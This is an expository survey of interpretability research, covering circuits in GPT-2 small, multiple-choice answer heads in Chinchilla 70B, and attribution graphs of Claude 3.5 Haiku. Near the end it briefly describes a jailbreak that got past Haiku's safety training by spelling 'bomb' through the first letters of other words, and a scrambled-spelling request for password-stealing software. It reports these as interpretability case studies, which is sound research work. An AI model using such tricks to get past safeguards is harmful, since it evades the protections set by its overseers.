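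Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used a transcoder whose features can write to every later layer, and found narrower entries. One feature affected the endings only when the start year was 11. Another was active only for start years from 6 to 14, and raised endings between about 10 and 30. Others favoured multiples of five, or even-numbered endings after odd start years. Goodfire chose all these features from a single prompt about the year 1711, which makes features specific to 11 more likely to appear. The feature for 11 was also active before small numbers in timestamps and dates in ordinary text, so it isn't simply an entry for that year.

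Narrow features also don't rule out a procedure. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) discusses neurons in Llama 3 8B that respond to sums in a certain range or with a certain remainder. Based on a small exploratory analysis, it suggests that these neurons may be parts of a method that works digit by digit.

Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism lies between memorization and general mathematical ability. The evidence supports the narrower description that late MLP layers make two-digit endings after the start year more likely in contexts that resemble a date range. Saying that the model "computes greater-than" is accurate for the original sentences but suggests an ability it lacks. A better test of whether the order of the years matters would be to shift the internal representation of the year from 30 towards 50 and see whether the cutoff moves through the years in between.

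Because of this uncertainty, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues later tracked only the attention heads behind this task and others as Pythia models trained (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024). They explained that no one yet understood well what the MLP layers and neurons do beyond the task.

### Gendered pronouns, starting from a graph

In the pronoun study, Mathwin and colleagues (2023) ran ACDC and then tried to interpret its graph, whereas Hanna's team built their circuit by hand, one round of patching at a time. *Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small*, a report from a weekend hackathon, used sentences such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which should continue with "he". The corrupted versions replaced the name with "That person".

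Conmy and colleagues present the work as an example of new research based on ACDC. The graph had separate nodes for the name, "is", "person" and the two tokens of "isn't", and grouped the other positions together. This avoided the problem in the docstring graph, where one node covered everything a head did throughout the prompt.

MLP layers were more important in this graph than in the IOI one. MLPs 3 and 5 had several connections at the name, MLPs 10 and 11 had the largest direct effects on the output, and MLP 7 at "is" had more incoming connections than any other node. From the graph, the analysts read three steps:

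1. At the name, head 0.4 and MLP 0 process the name's embedding, and further MLP layers pass the result on.
2. Heads 4.3 and 6.0 attend back to the name and bring this information to "is", where MLP 7 processes it.
3. At the end of the sentence, heads 9.7 and 10.9 attend to "is" and use the information there to favour the right pronoun.

Mathwin's team then checked the attention patterns in runs without patching. Head 0.4 attended from the name to itself, heads 4.3 and 6.0 attended to the name, and heads 9.7 and 10.9 attended to "is", as the three steps require. Path patching on the intermediate nodes gave further evidence that the route through "is" matters.

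These checks are evidence for the path the information takes, but not for what that information is. Path patching is also similar to the method that selected the edges, so it checks consistency more than it tests the circuit independently. The study had no equivalent of the IOI experiments that separated the name signal from the position signal. One such experiment would patch the activations at "is" from a sentence about Sarah into one about Paul, and then into one about another woman. If the activations carry only gender, the first patch should change the pronoun and the second should make almost no difference.

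### Information stored at "is"

The most surprising part of the graph is that MLP 7 acts at the word "is", which has no gender, even though the final heads could have attended directly to the name. Conmy and colleagues say that simpler tools such as saliency maps, which estimate how much each input word affects the answer, could not have revealed this. A saliency map would highlight the name, where the information comes from, but not the intermediate word where the model stores it.

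An analyst who started by looking for heads that attend from the end of the sentence to the name would probably have missed it too. A more thorough hand search might have found it, since Heimersheim and Janiak found the comma's role in the docstring task by patching every position. The automated search also depended on a human choice, because the graph could single out "is" only if the analysts gave that word its own nodes. If they had grouped it with the other words, MLP 7 would still have appeared, but the graph would not have shown the position that made it interesting.

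Conmy and colleagues describe the finding as early evidence of what later research called summarization, in which a model gathers information at a word or punctuation mark that has little meaning of its own. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) tested this on short stories about people's moods. With attention patterns held fixed, changing the information stored at commas often mattered as much as changing the phrases before them, and sometimes more.

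### What the MLP layers do with a name

The three steps mostly describe how information moves between positions. They don't show where the model turns "Dave" into something that favours "he". MLPs 3 and 5 are plausible candidates because they act at the name, but MLP 7 could also contribute. The summary gives no role to MLPs 10 and 11, even though they have the largest direct effects on the output.

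The corrupted prompts make these roles harder to separate. Replacing "Dave" with "That person" removes both the name and the gender it indicates, so the graph may include components that only detect whether the sentence names a person. Tigges and colleagues instead swapped male and female names in their version of the task, which keeps a name in both prompts and isolates the gender.

Even "finds the gender of a name" may be too narrow a label for these layers. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) extracted circuits from two larger models, Llama-3.1-8b and Olmo-7b, using sentences that had the same ending but were about Mary, a sister or a nurse. In Llama, circuits for words that are female or male by definition recovered most of the performance on stereotyped occupations and traits, and vice versa. Circuits based on names transferred least well, so some of the processing may be specific to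 names. This evidence comes from different models and from overlapping edges, so it can't show what GPT-2 small's MLP layers compute.

Using methods from the greater-than study, analysts could read the outputs of MLPs 10 and 11 at the end of the sentence as scores for "he" and "she", then look for the neurons responsible. This would work less well for MLP 7, whose output at "is" affects the pronoun only after later heads have moved and transformed it with their own matrices. Mathwin and colleagues called their circuit preliminary and said that both the circuit and its algorithm needed more work.

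## Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla 70B

By 2023, researchers had worked out circuits only in language models far smaller than the leading ones. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. Working by hand, they found a small group of components that produce the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. They could only partly explain what the most important components represent.

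### Knowing the answer and naming its letter

The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark that covers subjects from high school biology to professional accounting. Each prompt gives a question and four options labelled (A) to (D), then ends with "Answer: (". The model has to work out which option is right and then output its letter. The team studied only the second step, not how Chinchilla retrieves the facts.

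Smaller versions of Chinchilla can't do this second step. The 70-billion-parameter model got 68% of MMLU questions right when scored on the letter it chose, and 65% when scored on the text of the options. The 7-billion-parameter model got 32% by text but only 26% by letter, where chance is 25%, so it seems to have known some of the answers without being able to give the letter. On a synthetic test that needs no knowledge, only matching a word fragment to one of the options, only the largest model beat chance. The smaller ones divided their probability evenly among the four letters.

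Lieberum's team suspected that the smaller models had been trained on too few multiple-choice questions, rather than being too small for the task. Later findings by Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, support this. They found that a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion parameters could answer such questions. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to do so between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, when its accuracy on a simple copying version of the task rose from near chance to almost 100%.

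### Forty-five components

Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers. Patching them one at a time takes a separate run for each, so the team began with logit attribution, which scores all of them in one run. It works like the logit lens in the greater-than study. With the model's final rescaling held fixed, a component's contribution to the score of letter X is

(u_X · f) / r

where f is the component's output at the last token, u_X is the direction that raises the score of X, and r is the rescaling factor. The team then subtracted the component's average contribution to the four letters. For example, a head that adds 2.0 to A and 0.4 to each of the other letters (invented figures) has an average of 0.8, so its net effect on A is 1.2. Like the logit difference, this measure misses components that only establish what kind of answer is needed, here a letter.

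Across 128 prompts from six topics that Chinchilla handles well, 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers, less than 1% of the total) accounted for 80% of the summed positive effect on the right letter. The team checked this by running the model on one question while inserting the outputs of all 45 components from another question. This recovered most of the model's accuracy on the second question.

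Patching the components individually showed that a component's total effect, which includes its influence through later components, only loosely matched its direct effect. When B was the right answer, almost all 45 components had a negative total effect, and the team didn't know why. They didn't use total effects to shorten the list, so it may include components whose contributions later components cancel.

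The team sorted the heads by their attention patterns. They multiplied each attention weight by the size of the value vector at that position, so that attention to a position with little to read counted for little. Four groups emerged, with blurred boundaries:

- **Correct letter heads** attend from the last token to the label of the right answer.
- **Single letter heads** attend mostly to one fixed letter, whichever answer is right.
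- **Uniform heads** attend about equally to all four labels.
- **Amplification heads** attend to the last few tokens and, the team guessed, strengthen information that is already there.

Most of the 13 MLP layers were also specialised, and each helped strongly only when the correct answer was one particular letter or either of two. Some of Chinchilla's skill may therefore come from the sum of many narrow contributions rather than from a general procedure for finding the right label.

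The correct letter heads looked most like a general procedure. They attend to the right option's label, which comes before the option's text, so the label's position can't contain information about that text. Information about which option is right must usually reach these heads from somewhere else. Path patching into their queries pointed to a few earlier heads, especially 24.18, which the team called content gatherers. These attend from the last token to the end of the right option's text. Head 24.18 has little direct effect on the output but a very large total effect, as expected if it works by influencing where the correct letter heads attend.

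This part of the analysis was preliminary. The team didn't find out how the content gatherers recognise the right option, but speculated that the gatherers' queries hold a compressed version of the question.

### Compressing queries and keys

To explain a correct letter head, the team had to say what its query and keys have in common when they match. They collected the query at the last token and the keys at the four labels over 1,024 prompts, and split each into its average and a remainder:

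q · k = q̄ · k̄ + δq · k̄ + q̄ · δk + δq · δk

Here q̄ and k̄ are the averages, and δq and δk are the deviations from them. The first two terms are the same for every label, so they can't affect which one is chosen. The third could if the keys encoded which option was right, but in practice only the last term depended on the right answer. The query therefore determines the choice, and the keys distinguish the labels.

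Next, the team used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Three directions captured roughly 65–80% of the variation in queries and keys. Recomputing the heads' attention using only these three and patching it in had the same effect on the model's performance as using the full vectors. In a plot of head 40.62, which has the largest direct effect, the keys form four tight clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries point towards the matching corners but are more spread out.

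Compression alone is weak evidence of what the dimensions represent. Four cluster centres, measured from their common average, always fit in three dimensions, so any code that distinguishes four labels could produce this result. The dimensions might represent the letters themselves or each option's place in the list. Ordinary prompts can't distinguish these possibilities, because A always comes first and B second.

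### Changing the labels

The team guessed that the three dimensions encode "Nth item in a list". If so, the same dimensions should still work when the second option is called E instead of B. They altered the prompts and compared the effect of the compressed attention with that of the full attention:

| Change to the prompt | Result with three dimensions |
|---|---|
| Periods or semicolons instead of new lines | No significant difference |
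| No introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | Recovers a third to half of the loss |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 as labels | The heads seem to contribute nothing |

Loss here is the negative log probability of the right label. The result for random letters falls between the two hypotheses. If the heads encoded only list position, switching to random letters would not have raised the loss, while a code for the letters A to D should not have worked for other letters. The team concluded that the heads use both kinds of information.

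The results with numbers are harder to interpret because Chinchilla did badly on those prompts even without patching. The team had also changed the format and wording to suit how the model tokenizes numbers. They noticed that the heads paid almost no attention to the numbers, although the values there seemed intact, which suggests that the matching failed rather than the copying.

With new labels, the key vectors point in nearly the same directions as before, and the query vectors in roughly similar ones (the cosine similarity is mostly above 0.6, where 1 means the same direction). But both are shorter, which lowers the match scores and makes the attention less decisive. This may be because the model has read far more lists labelled A to D than lists labelled O, E, B, P. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-VL,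 a model that also processes images, where the same heads attend to the labels across several sets of labels, but more decisively for some sets than others.

Lieberum's team wrote their explanation as a short program. It gives each label an item number, finds the label with the correct number, and raises the score of that label's letter. They warned that "item number" is accurate only as a first approximation, since it implies that the labels' names don't matter. For example, the program gives no reliable prediction for a list labelled 1, 2, C, D.

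The methods for locating components therefore worked on a model hundreds of times larger, but the explanation of what those components represent failed when the labels changed. The model's size may not be the reason. Nanda, a co-author, wrote in a forum post about the study that nothing fundamental broke at scale, and guessed that such representations are "pretty messy at all scales". The explanations of the indirect object and docstring circuits support his guess, since both had exceptions even in small models.

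A weakness of the compression test is that it finds whatever varies most, leaving the analyst to guess what that is. The method in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) starts from a candidate feature instead. It measures how queries and keys vary together under two conditions that differ only in that feature, and the difference between the measurements isolates the dimensions that carry it. In a designed task with known features, the method recovered the right number of dimensions. The paper then applies it to large language models to find dimensions for categories of meaning and for binding, the link between an item and its attributes.

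### Later studies of multiple-choice heads

Wiegreffe and colleagues offer a possible reason for the partial result with random letters. In an Olmo model, they used patching to trace the choice between A, B, C and D mainly to one head in layer 24. When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, the model's intermediate layers first favoured A to D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right labels only at layer 29. A Qwen model did the same. These models may first represent the answer's position as one of the usual letters, then convert it to the label in the prompt. Nobody has checked this in Chinchilla, whose weights are not public.

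In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) separated the two steps more directly in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to identify the correct answer. They then shuffled the labels without moving the options. Just after the last option, the probes could still identify the correct option's position but not its new letter, while near the end of the prompt the probes could identify the letter but no longer the position.

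A probe can read information that the model doesn't use, so Wong and colleagues also patched the activations. Changing the probes' dimensions at the final "(" had a large effect on the answer, but changing them just after the last option had a negligible one. This experiment therefore doesn't show that the early signal controls the answer.

They had more success with a separate signal at the end of each option, a single direction that indicates whether that option is right. They altered prompts so that a different letter was right, then restored the signal's original values at the two options involved. This recovered 75% to 87% of the original letter's lost logit in Llama and 38% to 45% in Qwen, so marking an option as correct can make the model choose its letter.

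Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found heads that read a signal of this kind. They gave four models factual questions with passages arguing for a wrong answer. In Llama-3 8B, one head, 17.24, had by far the largest effect on whether the model gave in. Restoring only this head's original attention pattern raised the right answer's probability by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 47 for restoring its whole output. Persuasion therefore works mainly by changing where the head attends.

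These "decision heads" attend to the end of an option's text and copy that option's identity, so Sun and colleagues consider them closer to Chinchilla's content gatherers than to its correct letter heads. In the correct letter heads, the query indicates which option is right and the keys only identify the labels. In the decision heads, however, a single dimension of the keys largely determines which option gets the most attention, and the query mainly affects how strongly the head favours that option. Increasing the value of that dimension at any option made the models choose that option more often.

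The heads also affect answers when no persuasion is involved. On questions where extra evidence properly changes the answer, head 17.24 had the largest effect of Llama's 1,024 heads, and patching only its output produced the new answer in 44.6% of cases. These results fill part of the gap that Lieberum's team left, though in other models.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention by pairs of features, one in the query and one in the key. On a multiple-choice question, for instance, a feature at the end of the prompt that indicates an answer is needed can match a "correct answer" feature at one of the options. The method adds this information to attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on a single prompt. Earlier graphs were uninformative on multiple-choice questions because they took attention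 patterns as given.

However, a "correct answer" feature can't be the whole mechanism, because when the options come before the question, the model processes them without the information needed to identify the right one. *Correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats Lieberum's search for heads on three Llama 3 models that were at least 90% accurate whether the question or the options came first. Nearly the same heads had the largest direct effects in both orders, and the author concludes that the models mainly use some other mechanism.

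The heads with the largest direct effects are mostly the last ones in the chain, though. A head that turns a chosen option into a letter could work the same way regardless of how earlier heads made the choice, and the author allows for this possibility. A stronger test would put the question last and check whether the dimension that Sun and colleagues found still controls the decision heads.

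## Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lieberum's team found that the heads behind Chinchilla's answers respond to a mixture of letters and list positions. Heads and MLP layers are hard to use in an explanation because most of them do several unrelated jobs. Features are usually more specific, and an analyst can look up the passages that activate each one. These passages give the analyst an initial clue to each feature's meaning, but there are many more features to interpret than heads and layers.

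In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published two papers that explain language models' answers in terms of features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and tests it, largely on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. The method produces an attribution graph, which shows how the active features influenced one another and the model's next token.

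Each graph describes how the model produces one token after one prompt, whereas the studies of attention heads averaged results over many prompts built from the same templates. Analysts can start without designing a second set of prompts or choosing a wrong answer to compare with the right one. But they can't assume their explanation applies to other prompts until they check.

### A readable substitute for the MLP layers

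An attribution graph describes a replacement model rather than Haiku itself. In the replacement model, features stand in for the neurons of the MLP layers. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, the kind that Goodfire used on the year-comparison task. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at an average token.

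Letting a feature write to many layers shortens the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into a few features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents how the model works if the model reinforces "Copenhagen" layer by layer.

The substitute is also imperfect. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with features, its most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts. They therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt:

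- At every layer and position, they add an error node, which supplies whatever part of the MLP output the features failed to reproduce.
- They fix the attention patterns, and the rescaling of the residual stream, at their values in the original model's run.

The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the features compute the same thing as the MLP layers.

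Because the attention patterns are fixed, the strength of an edge is simply the source feature's activation multiplied by a weight that is constant for that prompt, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, if a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5 (both figures invented), the edge contributes 1.5. But fixing the patterns also means that the graph shows what information the attention heads moved between positions, but not why they attended to those positions. The graph also can't explain error nodes, which have no incoming edges and no interpretable content.

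### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so an algorithm first removes the less important parts. For each node, it takes the absolute strengths of the incoming edges and scales them to sum to one. The strength of a path is the product of its scaled edge strengths, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. To use invented figures, if "Texas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "say Austin", and "say Austin" supplies 0.4 of the input to the output, that path adds 0.2 to the influence of "Texas".

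The default settings keep the most influential nodes, up to 80% of the total influence, and then the edges that carry 98% of what remains. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues show the effect of different settings on a prompt where the model has to complete the acronym of the "International Advanced Security Group":

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
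|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

*Circuit Tracing* defines the completeness score as the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and prompt tokens rather than from error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. Anything the algorithm has pruned counts as error. A score of 0.70 therefore means that the graph accounts for 70% of the weighted inputs to its nodes. It doesn't mean that the 55 nodes could produce 70% of the model's performance by themselves, which is closer to what faithfulness measures for a circuit of heads.

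The researchers chose the default by hand, as a compromise between keeping the important paths and keeping the graph readable. Many pruned graphs are much larger than this one, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

### Reading and grouping the features

Lindsey's team introduced the manual analysis with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

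To label a feature, an analyst reads the passages that activate it most strongly, checks which tokens it directly promotes, and looks at what it connects to in the graph. Features in early layers often respond to particular words, and those in late layers often promote particular tokens. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take more work to label.

Different kinds of evidence about a feature can suggest different labels. One feature responds to landmarks in central Texas, but the token it promotes most is "Austin", so the team labelled it "say Austin". Another mainly promotes the capitals of countries, yet responds most strongly to lists of U.S. states and their capitals. A third promotes tokens that seem unrelated, but often becomes active just before the name of a country's capital. The team labelled both of these "say a capital".

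Such labels can be wrong even when the examples seem clear. Ameisen and colleagues found this with addition features, whose activity they could plot on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. From text examples alone, they had thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5. The plot showed that it is active only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. They made many such mistakes, and they expect worse in areas such as refusals, where no one can list every possible input.

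Next, the analyst groups features into supernodes. The "Texas" supernode contains features for different contexts related to the state, including one for its law and government. These differences don't matter when the question is about the capital, so the team treated all the features as "Texas". On a question about Texan courts, the law and government feature might belong in a different group. The "capital" supernode combines features for the exact word with others that respond to the concept in several languages.

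The members of a supernode should generally promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction. Beyond that, the grouping depends on what the analyst wants to show. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering algorithms, but these couldn't produce all the groupings they needed. They didn't measure the quality of their own groupings and left readers to judge whether the groupings made sense.

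The analyst then follows the strongest edges back from the output. In the Dallas graph, this gave the following account:

1. The "Dallas" features, with some help from the "state" features, activate the "Texas" group.
2. Separately, the "capital" features activate the "say a capital" group.
3. "Texas" and "say a capital" together raise the score of "Austin", both directly and through the "say Austin" group.
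4. A weaker explanation is also present, as an edge runs directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

The graph therefore contains both the two-step route and the shortcut. This account leaves out much of the graph, including a late feature that lowers the score of "Austin" when that is the likely next word. Lindsey and colleagues often see such features and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence. Wang's team suspected something similar of the negative heads in GPT-2 small.

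It is also unknown how much of the answer the account covers. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether the simplified diagrams are sufficient on their own, because the diagrams omit features that the model needs but that explain little, such as those indicating that a prompt is about mathematics.

Tracing can also contradict an analyst's expectations. Lindsey's team asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". The graph led back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line had begun, although the team had assumed that the model would choose the rhyme on reaching the last word. Changing these features altered the final word, but only when the team changed them at the line break. Heimersheim and Janiak had to list candidate algorithms for docstrings before testing them, whereas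 Lindsey's team found one in the graph that they hadn't considered. Lindsey's team found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined, so the mechanism may not be general, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

### Replacing Texas with California

An attribution graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers test it by changing features there. They first suppressed each supernode in the Dallas graph by setting its features to −2 times their original activations. They had fixed the labels and groupings beforehand, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. In the table, percentages for groups are relative to their normal activation:

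| Suppressed group | Most likely answers | Effect on other groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | Austin (98%) | – |
| Dallas | Albany (34%), Sacramento (33%) | "Texas" and "say Austin" fall to 0% |
| Texas | Nothing above 11%; Austin gets 6% | "say Austin" falls to 21% |
| capital | Texas (66%) | "say a capital" and "say Austin" fall to 5% or less |
| say a capital | Texas (76%) | "say Austin" falls to 18% |
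| state | Austin (91%) | – |

These results fit the proposed steps. Without the "Dallas" features, the model still names a state capital, but of the wrong state. Without the "capital" features, it still has the right state but no longer gives its capital. The "state" features have little effect.

The team then tried to change the intermediate step. They ran the method on the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California", and the model answered "Sacramento". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports four more substitutions, using features from prompts about Savannah, Vancouver, Shanghai and Thessaloniki:

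| Group activated instead of "Texas" | Multiplier | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | Sacramento (97%) |
| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta (78%) |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria (92%) |
| China | 8 | Beijing (66%) |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople (93%) |

The substitutions are stronger evidence than the suppressions. Many kinds of disruption can lower the probability of "Austin", but they are unlikely to produce the capital of the substituted place by accident. The "Dallas" features remained active throughout, so the model can't be relying only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin.

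The experiments don't show how much each route contributes to the normal answer. Setting "Texas" to −2 times its activation does more than remove it, and could also override the shortcut. The places that aren't U.S. states needed a much stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest this is because those places fit less naturally into a mechanism for states.

The researchers often had to use such exaggerated values because setting features to zero didn't meaningfully change the model's answer, probably because the features capture only part of each mechanism and the rest continues to operate.

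The method also guarantees some apparent confirmations. Because a feature can write to many layers, the researchers must choose the last layer at which to apply an intervention. They hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to that layer and let the model recompute them after it. Within the fixed range, one feature affects another just as the graph's direct edge predicts, since both calculations use the same weights. A drop in "Texas" after suppressing "Dallas" may therefore not test the graph. A change several steps later is evidence because it could have failed to appear, and Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's answer.

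Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Haiku because its weights aren't public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a software library that builds attribution graphs for open models and lets users change features and observe the effect. The developers had already used it to study multi-step reasoning in two small models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

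To test the graphs more systematically, Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts and disabled every feature in each graph, one at a time. They compared the graph's estimate of each feature's influence on later features with the measured change in those features. The Spearman correlation between the two, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.72. Few pairs of features had a large estimated influence but no measured effect, or the reverse.

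This supports using the graph to decide which connections to investigate. But the test compared only the sizes of effects, not whether they were increases or decreases. A correlation between rankings also doesn't show that the graph predicts how large an effect will be.

A more demanding test compared the replacement model with the original after making the same change to both. In the 18-layer model, the two responded similarly one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Errors compounded over further layers, so the predicted direction of the effect gradually became less accurate and its predicted size could be very inaccurate. The researchers suspect that much of the size error comes from holding the rescaling of the residual stream constant, because the original model can dampen a change that the replacement model can't.

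For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one route that works out the last digit of the sum and another that works out its approximate size. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95. The last digit changed but the approximate size did not, as the graph predicts. A second test did not support the more detailed explanation that the model got the 8 by adding 9 to itself. If it had, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have made it add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91.

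### Prompts on which the graph doesn't help

Lindsey's team got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the one about Dallas. For some of the failures, more time studying the graph wouldn't help, because it doesn't contain the needed information.

The simplest case is a repeated name. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph has edges from "Sally" features at the earlier mention to the output, which shows only that the model copied the word. It doesn't explain why the model attended to that word, because it takes the attention patterns as given. Earlier studies of attention heads had already explained such cases with induction heads, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could be seen as a step backwards for them.

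Attribution graphs fail on multiple-choice questions for the same reason. The researchers asked Haiku when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph linked the answer "B" to features for the label B, but omitted the step that identified 1945 as correct. Searching by hand, the researchers found three features that seemed to mark correct answers, and experiments confirmed that these mattered. But they could only guess how attention used the features. Lieberum's team had tried to fill the same gap for Chinchilla by patching the queries of its attention heads.

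On unusual text, the transcoder may have no suitable features. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled spelling and random capitals, and the model refused. Features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse.

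Error nodes also limit the analysis of ordinary cases. Even the largest transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22%, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that errors contribute significantly to the graphs they chose to present.

A graph also shows only active features, so it can't explain a behaviour that depends on a feature being inactive. By default, Haiku's active features include some that lead it to say it can't answer a question. When a question concerns a familiar person, such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress these "can't answer" features, which then disappear from the graph. The team found this mechanism by comparing Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin, for whom the "can't answer" features stayed active. This method works only if an analyst can think of a suitable second prompt, a task that attribution graphs were meant to avoid.

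The same problem arose with a prompt that got past the model's safety training by spelling "bomb" with the first letters of other words. The graph showed why Haiku began to comply but not why it hadn't refused. Lindsey's team guessed that the model had not yet connected the bomb with the request to make one. When they activated a "make a bomb" feature at the decoded word, the model refused immediately, but only if they let the attention patterns change. The standard version of their test would not have shown this effect.

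Finally, a graph may contain the relevant features but be too complex to summarise. Reading one can take over an hour, and Lindsey and colleagues had not applied the method to prompts longer than about 100 tokens. Long chains of reasoning are harder to analyse because each step adds nodes and loses some information. Each graph explains only one token, so when an answer develops over several sentences, it may be unclear which token to trace.

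Very specific features also complicate the graphs. Ameisen's team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no general "say 'during'" feature active on all of them. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features became narrower as the transcoder grew. An analyst can group these features into one supernode, but must do so again for every prompt, and two graphs may then show the same mechanism without sharing any features. This makes it hard to tell whether an explanation generalises.

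### Attributing attention to pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues, from the same group at Anthropic, extended the graphs to cover attention. If the residual stream is approximately a sum of features, the match score between a head's query and key splits into a sum over pairs of features:

score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢ · W fⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the activation of a feature at the attending position, and bⱼ is the activation of a feature at the position the head might attend to. The features' directions are fᵢ and fⱼ, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Other terms cover a constant bias and the part of the stream that the features don't reproduce. The analyst sorts the pairs by size and reads the largest.

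The analyst also needs to know which heads to examine. An edge in the original graphs can span many layers, and the number of routes through heads grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath's team therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then passes through at most one head at a time, so the method can calculate every head's share. The drawback is that effects passing through MLP layers are no longer linear, so these edges may be harder to interpret and more specific to the prompt.

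The method filled in most of the missing explanation for "Aunt Sally":

1. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to "Aunt" because a "first name" feature matches a feature for titles that precede names. They bring over the information that Sally is the name of an aunt.
2. At the second "Aunt", other heads look for names in general, and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. They attend to "Sally" and copy the name.

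When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for an aunt. They had to do this in roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they held the attention of the remaining heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many, so other heads had probably been compensating, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

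An induction head normally looks for whatever followed the current word last time, but in this account the heads also use meaning, because they look for a type of name. The study didn't examine how the model uses position, which might matter if the text mentioned two aunts and the model had to choose the more recent one.

On the World War II question, the heads that lead to "B" respond to the "correct answer" features. They always tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing these features at option B and adding them at A or C changed the model's choice. The method thus explained the step that the original graph had skipped, but not the one before it. The "correct answer" features seem to combine information about 1945 with information about the end of the war, but error nodes hide how that information gets there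 from the question.

In another example, Haiku says "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected it to recall the right colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Features at "banana" fed into a "plausible properties" feature for yellow and a "discordant statements" feature for red, with no obvious reason for the difference. The difference lay entirely in the heads that carried the edges. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and the other when it doesn't.

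To test this, the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" only in these heads' queries, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to distinguish correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones, such as 18 + 6 = 23. The original graphs added all the heads' contributions together, so they couldn't show this mechanism.

The method explains attention scores rather than the attention pattern. How much a head attends to one position also depends on the scores of the other positions, so a full explanation has to show why those scored lower. Their scores are available, but analysts must look through them by hand to find the important ones.

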